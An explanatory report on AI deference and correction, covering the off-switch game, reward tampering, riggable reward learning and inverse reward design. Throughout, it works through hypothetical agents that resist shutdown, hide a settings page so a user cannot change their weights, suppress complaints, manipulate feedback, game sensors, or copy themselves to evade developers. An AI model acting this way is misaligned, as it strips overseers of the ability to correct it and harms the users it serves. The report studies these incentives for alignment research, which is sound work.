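Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, names the general problem and illustrates it with an AI system that is unsure which of three utility functions is right. The system starts to optimise the first, sees its programmers approach the shutdown button, and concludes that the second or third must be right. Shutting down can look better than guessing between those two, because the programmers will go on to pursue whichever function is right. But the system may also be able to avoid shutdown,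 gather all the evidence it can, and then optimise what it has learned. If so, it has to weigh the expected value of shutting down against the value of acting later with much better information. The prospect of learning later therefore gives it a reason to resist now, while it is still uncertain. The agent in the calculation likewise bypasses the judge at the first step, before it has learned anything.

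One fix Arbital considers is to make the system believe that it cannot learn from observation which function is right. This conflicts with the reason for deferring, because deference makes sense only if people act differently depending on which function is right, and in that case watching them is informative. The entry discusses a system that learns by observing people. A system that observes its own reward has a more direct source of evidence and doesn't depend on people to keep supplying it.

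An agent can become less deferential even when it learns only from people. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who sometimes errs and gives a robot an order at every step. The robot infers her preferences from the orders and then does what it thinks she would want. It earns more reward than a robot that simply obeys, but only by disobeying some of the time. As its estimate of her preferences improves, it obeys less, until it follows an order only when the order is the best one. The less rational the person is, the more the robot eventually gains from disobeying her, though her noisier orders also make it slower to learn. Obedience would presumably fall faster in an agent that could also see its score.

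When Milli and colleagues omitted some of the features the person cares about from the robot's model, the robot became less obedient than it should have been. Adding irrelevant features made it more obedient. An agent that takes G as its goal resembles the robot with missing features, except that it could not learn from any number of orders that anything was missing, because after the trial in the calculation it is certain of g.

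### Trials that cannot be undone

That result depends on the agent losing little when it tries a bad action. Suppose instead that a bad first step commits the agent to all 100 steps, as when a chemical leak cannot be cleaned up. Acting without asking is now worth 100 × 1 = 100, while asking a perfect judge is still worth 108.33. The gain from asking is a hundred times what it was, because the agent is again making a single decision that covers all 100 steps.

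In intermediate tasks, some mistakes are permanent and others aren't. If one bad trial in ten is permanent, the gain from asking is 0.91, about eleven times the original figure, and the agent will accept a judge who errs in 0.8% of cases.

| Task | Gain from asking a perfect judge | Agent waits if the judge errs less than |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.083 | 7.1% |
| 100 steps, every bad trial can be undone | 0.083 | 0.08% |
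| 100 steps, one bad trial in ten is permanent | 0.91 | 0.8% |
| 100 steps, every bad trial is permanent | 8.33 | 7.1% |

(A mistaken refusal is permanent in every row, and the judge errs without regard to the stakes.)

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) studies agents that are certain to end up behaving optimally in any environment. In sufficiently difficult environments, such an agent has to keep trying everything, including whatever would destroy it. It therefore eventually either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so, which the paper counts as incapacitation. So learning by trial alone is a poor strategy for an agent in a world where some mistakes can't be undone, whatever its goal.

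*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) adds a mentor whom the agent can consult. Each round's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these chances. The paper proves that, in general, an algorithm must either consult the mentor constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn by standard methods, the agent can do nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to tasks in which actions change the later situation, provided the agent can carry knowledge over between similar states. In both papers, the agent needs help because trying things out is dangerous, and it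 needs less help as it becomes self-sufficient.

However, the risk of irreversible damage makes an agent more likely to defer only if the damage counts against the agent's goal. Neth discusses an example of Russell's in which an agent has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. The agent is fairly confident that people would accept this and has some doubt that it would read their answer correctly, so it goes ahead without asking. Neth's agent still has people's preferences as its goal. If its goal were instead the level of carbon dioxide, one of the signals that Silver and Sutton suggest for a science agent, the colour of the sky would not matter to it. It would have no permanent loss to avoid, so the reason for caution in the last row of the table would not apply.

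### When the person knows facts that the agent lacks

An agent that cares only about G still has reason to defer to someone who can predict G better than it can. Suppose the shop owner knows whether a supplier is about to go bankrupt. The pricing plan will raise profit by 10 if the supplier survives, which has a probability of 0.7, and lower it by 20 if the supplier fails. She would refuse the plan if she knew the supplier was about to fail, since she doesn't want to lose the money either. As in the two-outcome example from the off-switch game, but with profit in place of utility, waiting for her decision is worth 7 and acting at once is worth 1.

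Because she knows about the supplier, the agent also tolerates her other concerns. Suppose she turns down a fraction r of the profitable plans because they would annoy customers. Waiting is then worth 7·(1 − r), which is still more than 1 as long as r is below 6/7. The agent would therefore accept her refusing up to about 86% of the profitable plans because she also refuses the ones that would lose money, whether or not it is uncertain about what she wants.

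Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point in a footnote. An agent that knew the person's utility function exactly could still need an off switch, because it might lack some fact and choose a course that the person knows to be disastrous. This reason for deferring can also persist after repeated trials, unlike the judge's advantage in the second calculation, where one trial revealed g because g never changed. If there is a new supplier every month, the agent learns little about this month's supplier from last month's experience, and the owner keeps her advantage as long as she hears the news first.

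The agent usually has facts of its own as well, and then the effect of information on deference becomes hard to predict. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* gives each player a private observation and lets them choose their policies together so as to maximise a shared payoff. In its main example, a person wants to delete some files with the help of an AI assistant. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant generates code that works on one version only, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. The payoffs from running the code are these, and not running it gives 0:

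| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person has to decide without knowing the type of code. The average payoff from approving is −1 on version 1.0, so she refuses, and 2 on version 2.0, so she approves. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. Legacy code then contributes (3 − 1)/4, and modern code, which the person approves only on version 2.0, contributes 5/4. The total is 7/4, and no other pair of policies does as well, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024). So a perfectly rational person and an assistant that shares her payoff are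 better off when the assistant acts without asking her half the time.

If the person can also see the type of code, she knows everything that the assistant knows. The assistant can then always wait for her decision, she will approve exactly the two good combinations, and the expected payoff rises to (3 + 5)/4 = 2. If the assistant can see the version number instead, it can reach the same expected payoff without asking. The paper proves that, in general, a player who knows everything relevant that the other knows can make all the decisions, even if neither knows the full situation.

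Between those extremes, better information for the person can reduce deference. A variant of the example has three equally likely versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and two types of code. Type A works on 1.0 and 2.0, and type B works on 1.1 and 2.0. On the three versions, type A pays +1, −2 and +3, and type B pays −5, +3 and +3. If the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant does best by always waiting. She approves on 2.0 and refuses otherwise, for an expected payoff of 1. If she can see the full number, the best plan is for the assistant to run type A code without asking and wait only with type B, so she decides half as often. She then refuses on 1.0 and approves on the other two, and the expected payoff rises to 4/3.

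This happens partly because a request for approval conveys information. Under the new plan, the assistant asks only when the code is of type B, so the person knows the type when she is asked, and the full version number lets her use that knowledge. If the assistant also asked about type A, she would learn nothing from the request. But the same reversal can occur with a person who infers nothing from being asked. Giving such a person more information can even lower the payoff, which could give the assistant an incentive to keep her less informed.

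Letting the assistant and the person communicate doesn't reliably restore deference. If the assistant can share everything it has observed, it can always defer to the person. If it can send only short messages, giving it more possible messages sometimes makes it defer less. If the person can share everything she has observed, the assistant never needs to defer.

All these results assume free feedback, a single round and a shared payoff. The shop agent and its owner share a payoff only to the extent that her decisions track profit, as they do when a supplier is about to fail. The agent also has more reason to act alone because what it has learned from thousands of price changes is hard to put into a message the owner could take in, whereas she can tell it about the supplier in one sentence. Once she does, it has a reason to drop the plan and no longer has any reason to let her decide.

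## When people's reactions are part of the reward

The shop agent could bypass its owner without penalty, because its goal was profit and her annoyance did not count. A designer could include her annoyance in the reward. Silver and Sutton propose something close to this and see it as a safety advantage of agents that learn from the consequences of their actions.

### Weights that the user can adjust

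Silver and Sutton grant that an agent pursuing one fixed signal would not serve whatever goals its users happen to have. Their remedy is a learned reward function, a neural network that takes in the agent's dealings with the user and the environment and puts out a single number. The network picks out and combines the signals that suit the user's goal, such as heart rate, sleep and step count for fitness, or exam results for learning Spanish. Her feedback, such as how satisfied she is, then fine-tunes the network. In the simplest case the reward is a weighted sum of n signals,

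G_w = w₁·g₁ + … + wₙ·gₙ,

and the system optimises at two levels. At the lower level, the agent looks for the policy that earns the most G_w under the current weights w. At the upper level, the system adjusts w so that the resulting behaviour gets better feedback. The sensors supply data all day and the user only has to react now and then, so a little human data can steer a lot of autonomous learning.

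Feedback only has to put the plans in the right order, as the earlier choice between training plans shows. The hard plan scored 10 but caused the user 15 points of knee damage, and the harmless gentle plan scored 6. If knee damage has weight v in the reward, the hard plan scores 10 − 15v. The assistant switches to the gentle plan once v passes 4/15, or about 0.27, although the correct weight is 1. However, if none of the signals responds to the state of her knee, no choice of weights will help.

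Silver and Sutton's strongest claim is that such an agent could recognise when its behaviour is causing people concern, dissatisfaction or distress, and change course. They apply this to a thought experiment in which an AI system told to make paperclips uses up the whole planet. They argue that signs of human concern would lead to a change in the reward function long before then, much as people revise the goals they set for each other when they notice someone gaming them. They don't claim that this guarantees perfect alignment, and Silver said in a podcast interview that he did not want to claim to have the answers and that an enormous amount of research remained.

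### Two reasons to heed a complaint

An agent may heed a complaint because the complaint helps it learn about its goal, or because the complaint lowers its reward. The two reasons lead to much the same behaviour as long as the agent can avoid complaints only by not doing things people complain about.

Consider again the action worth +10 or −20 to the person, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and a known reading of 5. When only the reading counted, the agent bypassed her, because acting was worth 5 and waiting 3.5. Now suppose she complains whenever the action harms her, and each complaint reduces the agent's reward by 20. Acting at once is then worth 5 − 0.3 × 20 = −1. Waiting is still worth 3.5, because she stops the harmful action before it gives her a reason to complain. The deference incentive Δ rises from −1.5 to 3.5, and any penalty above 5 would make waiting the best choice. Rewarding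 an agent for people's reactions can therefore restore deference even when the agent has no interest in what they want.

But suppose the agent can also act and keep the complaint from registering, which reduces its reward by k. It might hide the complaint form, or talk her out of her worry. This option is worth 5 − k, which is more than waiting whenever k is below 1.5. The penalty doesn't affect that comparison, so raising it from 20 to 2,000 would change nothing unless suppression sometimes fails. If k = 1 and suppression fails with probability q, the option is worth 4 − 6q, and the agent waits if q is above 1/12, or about 8%. With a penalty of 100, it waits if q is above about 1.7%. A heavier penalty can therefore make the agent wait even when suppression fails less often, but a more capable agent will presumably also be better at suppression.

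Suppose an agent's goal is the person's utility and it treats her complaint as evidence. By suppressing the complaint, it loses k and gains nothing, since the harm is the same whether or not she mentions it. It also loses information. In the earlier example of ten repeated choices, her complaint would replace the visible score, which was worth 64 − 10 = 54 to an agent that asked nobody. An agent with no other source of information would therefore give up as much as 54 to keep her able to complain.

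Likewise, an agent rewarded for satisfied ratings gains by producing them, whether through good service or flattery. It may also gain by controlling the timing and wording of requests for ratings.

Silver and Sutton leave room for both designs. In their main text, feedback corrects the weights, so it provides information about what the reward should be. In a footnote, they add that one could also view human feedback as a single reward function that forms the agent's overall objective, with the weighted signals as a means to it. The reaction itself is then the reward, which gives the agent all the usual motives to control it.

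### Byrnes's objections

*“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that Silver and Sutton's plan would produce an agent that cooperates only while doing so increases its reward. Steven Byrnes works on aligning reinforcement-learning agents that plan with a model of the world, and agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably be of this kind.

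His first objection is that an agent can coerce feedback or game the measurements. If the reward depends on a step counter, the agent can strap the counter to a paint shaker. It can also drug the user to lengthen her sleep, or bribe whoever marks her Spanish exam. Adding her feedback to the reward gives the agent a reason to coerce her into giving positive feedback, and adding signs of happiness and distress gives it a reason to alter her so that she shows more happiness and less distress.

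One of this argument's three premises is that the agent plans well in the real world and is trying to raise its reward. Byrnes doesn't claim this of current language models, which he thinks get most of their behaviour from human text. He also notes that a planning agent usually consults a learned estimate of future reward, which can differ from the actual reward in unfamiliar situations, much as people refuse an addictive drug that they would enjoy. Such an agent might never try to seize its reward. The paint shaker is therefore a less certain prediction, but that is little comfort, because the agent would then be pursuing something that matches neither the reward signal nor the person's wishes.

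Another premise is that any measure of feedback can rise without the person being better off. Byrnes supports this with examples and offers to find the loophole in any reward function anyone writes down. This is persuasive, but it isn't a proof. A loophole also matters only when using it takes the agent less effort than doing the task, which in the calculation above meant that k was below 1.5.

The last premise is that people will not be able to correct the agent in time. Today, developers train an agent, see what it does, switch it off if they dislike the result, change the reward and try again. Byrnes expects this approach to work and make money for quite a while. It stops working when the agent plans well enough to treat the developers' intervention as another obstacle. The agent may then hide its intentions or copy itself elsewhere.

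His second objection is to the proposal's two levels. As he understands it, though he admits he may have misread it, a pair of buttons marked "good" and "bad" trains a small system inside the reward function, and that system sets the coefficients on 100 real-world signals. He calls the space of options "a 100-dimensional snake pit" and argues that a clever way of choosing the coefficients doesn't help if every setting leads to dangerous behaviour.

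One solution Byrnes considers is to reward the agent for short-term results, such as improving the user's fitness over the next hour. This would weaken the agent's motive to gain power over her, but it would also rule out the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. He makes the same complaint about MONA, a DeepMind technique that limits how far ahead an agent has reason to plan.

In the discussion below the essay, a reader suggested that developers may have to stop such agents from gaming their reward before the agents can become very capable, since an agent that does this also writes papers that look good and code that doesn't work. Byrnes replied that people only have to withhold the reward until they are sure the work has succeeded. He thinks a person with a reward button could get an agent to earn a lot of money this way. He says the method would fail for work that people are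 bad at judging, such as alignment research, because the agent would learn to convince them instead of being right. It would fail altogether once the agent could seize the button or threaten the person holding it. So Byrnes accepts that rewarded feedback can steer an agent that has no control over the feedback.

### Replies to Byrnes

Sutton replied on X in April 2025, and Byrnes answered him there. In his talks, Sutton has defended a different aim from the one Byrnes tests. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports Sutton's 2023 argument that it may one day be desirable, and even necessary, to grant advanced AI agents autonomy. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* describes the "decentralized cooperation" he favours as people or machines pursuing different goals to their mutual benefit. He considers this more robust than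 a common purpose, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025).

If agents don't need to share people's goals, a reward function that fails to capture those goals is less of a defect. But mutual benefit gives an agent a reason to defer only while Δ is positive, meaning that the agent gains more by leaving the decision to a person than by bypassing her. Byrnes makes a similar point about the Europeans who reached the Americas. They could have profited from trade with the people already living there, but they profited more by killing or enslaving them and taking what they had.

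A better reply to Byrnes is that a reward function that is dangerous to pursue for years can be fairly harmless for a week. An assistant with the wrong weights gives the user the hard plan for a week, her knee hurts, and the weights change. The proposal then needs each correction to arrive before the damage is serious, but it doesn't need to find a single safe setting among the 100 coefficients. It helps that, as Silver and Sutton mention, learning from physical experience takes time. Nobody can finish trials of a new drug overnight, for instance, which would slow an agent's discoveries about medicine, though not its use of what it already knows about handling people.

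The reply also works only if the agent lets the correction happen, and Byrnes's third premise is that it won't. Whether the agent would allow the correction depends on how it values a future in which its reward function is different.

### When the user is about to change the weights

Reward tampering means changing the process that produces the reward, or the inputs to that process, instead of doing the intended task. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) examine which of several designs give an agent a reason to do this. They draw a causal diagram of each design and check whether a path runs from the agent's action through the reward function to its reward.

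Suppose the fitness assistant will run for ten more weeks. Under the current weights, the hard plan earns 10 points a week and the gentle plan earns 6. Tonight the user will add a penalty for knee damage, which will lower the hard plan to −5 and leave the gentle plan at 6. The assistant predicts this correctly. It can leave her alone, hide the settings page so that the weights stay as they are, or talk her into rewarding it for each day she opens the app. The last option would earn it 20 points a week for sending reminders, and she would do no training. The assistant loses 1 point for either kind of interference.

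A *standard agent* judges each future week by the weights in force that week. It maximises the sum of R(sₜ; wₜ), where sₜ is the state of the world in week t and wₜ are the weights in that week. A *current-reward agent* judges all future weeks by today's weights and maximises the sum of R(sₜ; w_now). An *estimating agent* maximises the sum of R(sₜ; θ), where θ is what the user really wants, and treats the settings she enters as information about θ. Everitt and colleagues call this approach direct learning and count cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as an example.

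The current-reward agent judges its later choices by today's weights, even though it will make those choices using the new weights. One version of the agent takes this into account when it plans, and the other plans as if it would use today's weights for every later choice.

| Agent | Leave her alone | Hide the settings | Talk her into the app reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60 | 99 | **199** |
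| Current-reward, plans for the change | 60 | **99** | −1 |
| Current-reward, ignores the change | **100** | 99 | 99 |
| Estimating | **60** | 59 | 59 |

The standard agent steers the user towards the weights that are easiest to satisfy. The current-reward agent that plans for the change gains nothing from the app reward by today's weights, but it hides the settings so that she can't change those weights. She then gets ten weeks of the hard plan, which leaves her worse off by 50. A current-reward agent that ignores the change expects to continue the hard plan whatever she does, so hiding the settings would waste a point. It doesn't interfere, and it switches to the gentle plan the next morning, when the weights are new. The estimating agent's prediction already shows that she cares about her knee, so it would choose the gentle plan under any settings.

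These differences don't depend on the invented figures. Everitt and colleagues use a small grid in which an agent is meant to gather diamonds but starts with a reward function that mistakenly favours rocks. Visiting the user corrects the mistake, and stepping on certain squares changes what the agent is rewarded for. The standard agent makes both rocks and diamonds valuable and collects them. The current-reward agent that plans for the change avoids the user and gathers rocks. The current-reward agent that ignores the change when planning neither avoids the user nor steps on those squares, and ends up gathering diamonds. The estimating agent visits the user as soon as it can, provided it knows her correction is trustworthy.

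Only the estimating agent has a positive reason to want the user's decision, and only while it is unsure. Suppose it assigns a 50% chance to her being concerned about her knee. If she sets the weights tonight, it will choose the right plan either way and expects (60 + 100)/2 = 80. If it hides the settings, its best choice is the gentle plan, which it expects to yield 60 − 1 = 59. It therefore gains 21 by letting her set the weights, and 20 of that comes from what it learns. If it could learn as much by watching her climb the stairs, letting her decide would no longer add that 20.

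The current-reward agent that ignores the change gains only one point by not interfering. If hiding the settings helped with the hard plan by more than a point, the agent would hide them. It has no incentive to stop the user or to protect her access. Everitt and colleagues therefore think the choice between the two versions depends on whether it matters more that the agent guards its reward function against accidents or that the user can change it. A designer may make this choice unintentionally by picking a learning algorithm. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA, an algorithm that values an action by what the agent actually goes on to do, may plan for the change by default. Q-learning, which values an action by the best the agent could go on to do, may ignore it.

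The result for the agent that ignores the change assumes that the reward depends only on the state of the world, and that the weights affect the world only through the agent's own actions. Rewarding people's reactions can violate the second assumption. Suppose today's weights also reward the user's satisfaction, and the new settings come with a daily warning about her knee that would lower her satisfaction by 3 points over the ten weeks. Leaving her alone is now worth 97 and hiding the settings is still worth 99, so the agent hides them. A system that rewards her reactions and also uses them to adjust the weights can lose the indifference that made it correctable.

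Everitt and colleagues treat the paint shaker as a separate kind of tampering, since it leaves the weights unchanged and falsifies the sensor readings. One remedy is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from raw readings. An agent that has strapped the counter to the shaker knows that the user hasn't walked anywhere. This works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly and the agent's observations reveal real progress at least some of the time. The remedy could also deal with a rating given under threat, because the agent knows that the user isn't satisfied, but it would not help against an agent that makes her truly satisfied with a worse life.

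The estimating agent relies heavily on its designers to specify how the user's feedback relates to her wishes, because it never observes those wishes and so cannot learn the relation from data. If they specify it wrongly, the agent may dismiss a real correction as uninformative. It may also seek too much information and interrogate her to get it. All these designs address only tampering, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, so they do not help a user who cannot find safe weights, and Byrnes's snake pit objection still applies to them.

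### Learning the goal while acting on it

Silver and Sutton's agent learns its reward function while already acting on it. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study what can go wrong in that situation. In their example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and takes the answer as settling which reward function is right. The banker's reward is easier to earn, at 10 compared with 1 for the doctor's.

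Suppose a child chooses a career by asking one parent. If both parents would give the same answer, asking either one reveals a fact that was already settled. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning *uninfluenceable*, because the environment alone determines the right reward function and the agent can only find out about it. If the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the child can determine the answer by choosing which parent to ask. This process is *riggable*, because the agent's policy can change the average reward function it expects to end up with. A process is *unriggable* if that average is the same under every policy.

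Unriggable learning can still go badly. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent will play at chess, and the agent earns a point if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward so that it earns the point if its side loses. The two possible reward functions, one rewarding a White win and the other a Black win, remain equally likely, so the process is unriggable. But the agent reverses the reward because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

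When a process is riggable, an agent may accept a guaranteed loss to get the answer it prefers. If asking the mother subtracts 1 point under both reward functions, the child still asks her, because that yields 10 − 1 = 9 points and asking the father yields 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the reward functions of any riggable process can be relabelled so that the agent chooses a policy that is certain to do worse than another under all of them.

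They also trained agents on a small grid version of the example, where each step carries a penalty of 0.1 and the father stands closer than the mother. They compared these agents with a *counterfactual agent*, which pursues the reward function the mother would have named if the agent had gone straight to her.

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Reward by its own count | Reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
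|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Walks to the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the second case, the agent can predict the answer and avoids asking. Until it asks, its reward function is an even mixture of the rewards for the two careers, and half the banker reward is more than the full doctor reward.

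The fitness assistant could rig its weights without lying. The user mentions her knee pain if it asks for feedback after a hill run, but her knee feels fine after a rest day, so a standard agent asks then. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process which people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable". Silver and Sutton's proposal depends on such modification. The current-reward agent that ignores the change has no incentive to rig its weights, because it gains nothing from the weights it will have later, but it also doesn't plan for corrections it could foresee.

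Counterfactuals can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues compare two agents. The first is told to maximise whatever reward function is in an envelope an hour from now, so it can write its own. The second is told to maximise whatever reward function would have been there if nobody had switched it on, so it gains nothing by writing in the envelope. Similarly, the fitness assistant could pursue the weights that the user would have chosen if it had only recorded her data and never advised her. But then she would not have followed the hard plan or hurt her knee, and might never have added the penalty. Everitt and colleagues warn that a counterfactual agent may ignore corrections of this sort. These corrections include reactions provoked by the agent's own behaviour, which are the ones Silver and Sutton most want an agent to notice.

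Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the designs. The agent would estimate the user's wishes, but plan as if nobody would change its method of estimating them. It would have no reason to resist if the user replaced that method with a fixed reward function. The designers would still have to settle a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues note that even the child's rule of asking a parent would require the designers to define "asking" and "parent" in terms the agent could not reinterpret to its advantage.

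## When the signal is treated as evidence about what people want

The estimating agent in the fitness example sought the user's decision because it was trying to maximise what she really wants, U, and her settings were evidence of that. The same design can also treat an environmental signal, such as a step count or a profit figure, as evidence about U. The agent then gains nothing by inflating the signal, just as a doctor gains nothing by warming the thermometer. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx compares the way a reward signal updates an estimate of value to the way a signal from the retina updates an estimate of distance, and compares manufactured reward to an optical illusion because both are misleading evidence.

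This design restores the first premise of the deference argument, that the agent's payoff is the person's utility. The other premises may still fail, because an agent with good sensors may have little left to learn from the person.

### A gap that no sensor shows

As before, U = G + V, where V is everything the person cares about that the signal leaves out. Suppose the shop agent has tried a pricing plan for long enough to know its effect on profit exactly, and that effect is G = 1. V covers whether customers feel cheated and whether the staff can cope, and no sensor measures either. The agent's belief about V is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The owner knows V and allows the plan exactly when U is zero or more. The figures that follow are this report's own calculations from the off-switch formula.

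Acting at once is worth 1 to the agent. If it waits, it receives U when U is positive and nothing otherwise, so

Δ = Φ(1/σ) + σ·φ(1/σ) − 1.

| Standard deviation of the gap | Chance of refusal | Δ | Agent waits if the owner errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | 7.1% |
| 2 | 31% | 0.396 | 22% |

(The last column assumes that she errs without regard to the stakes.)

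An agent that pursued profit itself would bypass the owner in every row. It would expect to lose 1 whenever she refused, so its Δ would be −0.02, −0.16 and −0.31.

The agent can no longer learn by experiencing the signal what it would learn by asking a person. In the earlier 100-step task, one trial revealed what every step was worth, so asking a perfect judge gained the agent only 0.083 in total. If each step is instead worth 1 + V, with the same hidden V throughout and σ = 1, a trial reveals nothing new. Asking at the start then gains 100 × 0.083, or 8.3, and the agent will accept a judge who is wrong up to 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.08% before.

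Only the part of the gap that the owner knows counts toward Δ. Suppose σ is 2, but the owner can judge only whether the staff will cope, and nobody knows how customers will feel. If the staff question contributes a standard deviation of 0.5, Δ is 0.004, as in the first row, even though the agent is as uncertain as in the last row.

Better measurement also reduces deference. If σ is 1 and a customer survey removes three quarters of the variance in V, the agent's average gain from asking the owner afterwards falls from 0.083 to 0.030. A survey that revealed all of V would eliminate the gain. So the agent defers as long as the owner knows something about the gap that its other sources don't reveal.

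### The designer's reward function as an observation

The example took σ as given, but a real agent would need a way to judge how far to trust its signal. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) derives that judgment from the circumstances in which a designer chose the reward function.

A designer usually writes a reward function with certain situations in mind. The function leads to good behaviour in those situations but may give arbitrary scores in others. The paper therefore assumes that a designer is likely to choose a reward function to the extent that it leads to behaviour with high true utility in the training environment. Her function is a proxy for the true one, and an agent that knows where she intended to use it can infer what she probably wanted.

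The inference runs as follows. Each path the agent could take has a list of features, φ, such as the number of steps on grass. The true reward is a weighted sum of these features, wᵀφ, with unknown weights w. The designer writes proxy weights w̃. The agent works out how it would behave in the training environment M̃ under those weights, and calls the average feature counts of that behaviour φ̃. It then considers each candidate w and calculates how good the behaviour would be if w were the truth. By Bayes' rule,

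P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w)·exp(β·wᵀφ̃) / Z̃(w).

P(w) is the agent's prior belief, and β measures how skilled the designer is at choosing rewards. Z̃(w) sums the same exponential over every proxy she could have written, using the feature counts each would have led to. This term is needed because behaviour that scores well under w is weak evidence for w if every other proxy would have scored just as well.

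A small example, worked out for this report, shows what the formula does. Alice wants a robot to reach a target, and each step carries a penalty of 1. On her training map, a dirt path takes 6 steps and a shortcut takes 4, two of them on grass. Her reward function sends the robot along the dirt path. The robot considers whether each step on grass carries an extra penalty of 3 or no extra penalty. If there is an extra penalty, the dirt path is worth −6 and the shortcut −10. If there isn't, the dirt path is worth −6 and the shortcut −4. Suppose Alice could have written just two proxies, one for each route, and β is 1. She would choose the proxy for the dirt path 98% of the time if grass carried the extra penalty and 12% of the time if it didn't. Starting from even odds, the robot becomes 89% sure that grass carries the extra penalty.

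Suppose the robot later encounters lava. The training map had none, so every proxy's weight on lava is multiplied by a count of zero. The weight therefore drops out of both the exponential and Z̃, and the robot's belief about lava stays at its prior, whatever score Alice's function gives lava. A fitness assistant would be in the same position with knee injuries if its designers had tested its reward only on people with healthy knees. In terms of the gap, σ is small in situations like those the designer tested and large in unfamiliar ones.

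This uncertainty changes nothing if the robot simply maximises expected reward. Suppose the new map offers a route of 3 steps, one of them through lava, and a route of 9 steps around it. The robot thinks it equally likely that lava carries an extra penalty of 10 or none. The lava route averages −8 and the route around is worth −9, so the robot goes through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out this problem and have their robot choose the path that does best under the worst weights in a sample from its posterior belief. In the worst case, the lava route is worth −13, so the robot goes around. If it could ask Alice, it would cross the lava only when that was harmless and would expect (−3 − 9)/2 = −6, which is better than either route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave asking people to future work, though they expect it to be key. Inverse reward design therefore supplies the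 uncertainty that the deference argument needs, but the agent must also be given a person to ask.

The main experiment, Lavaland, measured how often a robot entered lava on a grid with dirt, grass and a target. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps added 5% lava. In two simple versions, the robot had an indicator for each kind of terrain. In one, the designer had not thought about lava. In the other, two sets of sensors agreed during training, but during the test one set registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. In both versions, the robot that used inverse reward design avoided lava better than a robot that took the proxy literally.

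Two harder versions removed the indicators. Instead, each square produced 50 numbers drawn from a distribution that depended on its terrain, and the proxy was based on samples of dirt, grass and target only. When the designer fitted a reward directly to the raw numbers, the results were close to those of the simple versions. When a classifier first sorted every square into one of the three familiar types, both robots did much worse, partly because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava square for the target. This is discouraging for agents that learn from environmental signals such as profit or a fitness score, because much of the detail is lost before the agent sees the number.

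The method has other limits. A robot that plans for the worst case avoids an unfamiliar pot of gold as carefully as lava. Computing Z̃ exactly means solving a planning problem for every possible proxy, so the experiments relied on approximations. One treats the proxy as if the designer had demonstrated the training behaviour β times. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up paper, makes explicit that the agent also has to know which proxies the designer could have chosen and how the agent itself would have behaved under each. The prior must include something close to the true reward. If the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of them would capture what Alice wants.

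### Readings that the agent could falsify

Inverse reward design treats the reward function as evidence about what people want. An agent can also treat each reading of the reward signal as evidence, but it might then falsify the readings to support a convenient conclusion. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter study this problem in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, where an agent uses its rewards to learn a utility function.

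In one example, an agent can either end up in a neutral position, worth 0, or lose a game. It assigns probability 2/3 to losing being worth −1 and 1/3 to losing being worth +1. It can also set its sensor to always read 1. If it does this and then loses, the reading will be 1, and under the agent's inference rule, that reading proves that losing is worth +1. The agent therefore expects 1 from losing and 0 from the neutral position, so it chooses to lose. The failure is general because the rule always sets the agent's estimate of utility equal to the reading, so the agent ranks actions exactly as one that simply maximises its reward would.

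Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to restrict the agent's actions. The agent holds two probabilities for each state s and reading r. B(r | s) is the probability that the sensor will show r. C(r | s) is the probability that the state is truly worth r, given what the agent currently believes about utility functions. An action is *consistency preserving* if

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reading r and every state s that the action might lead to. The agent may take only such actions.

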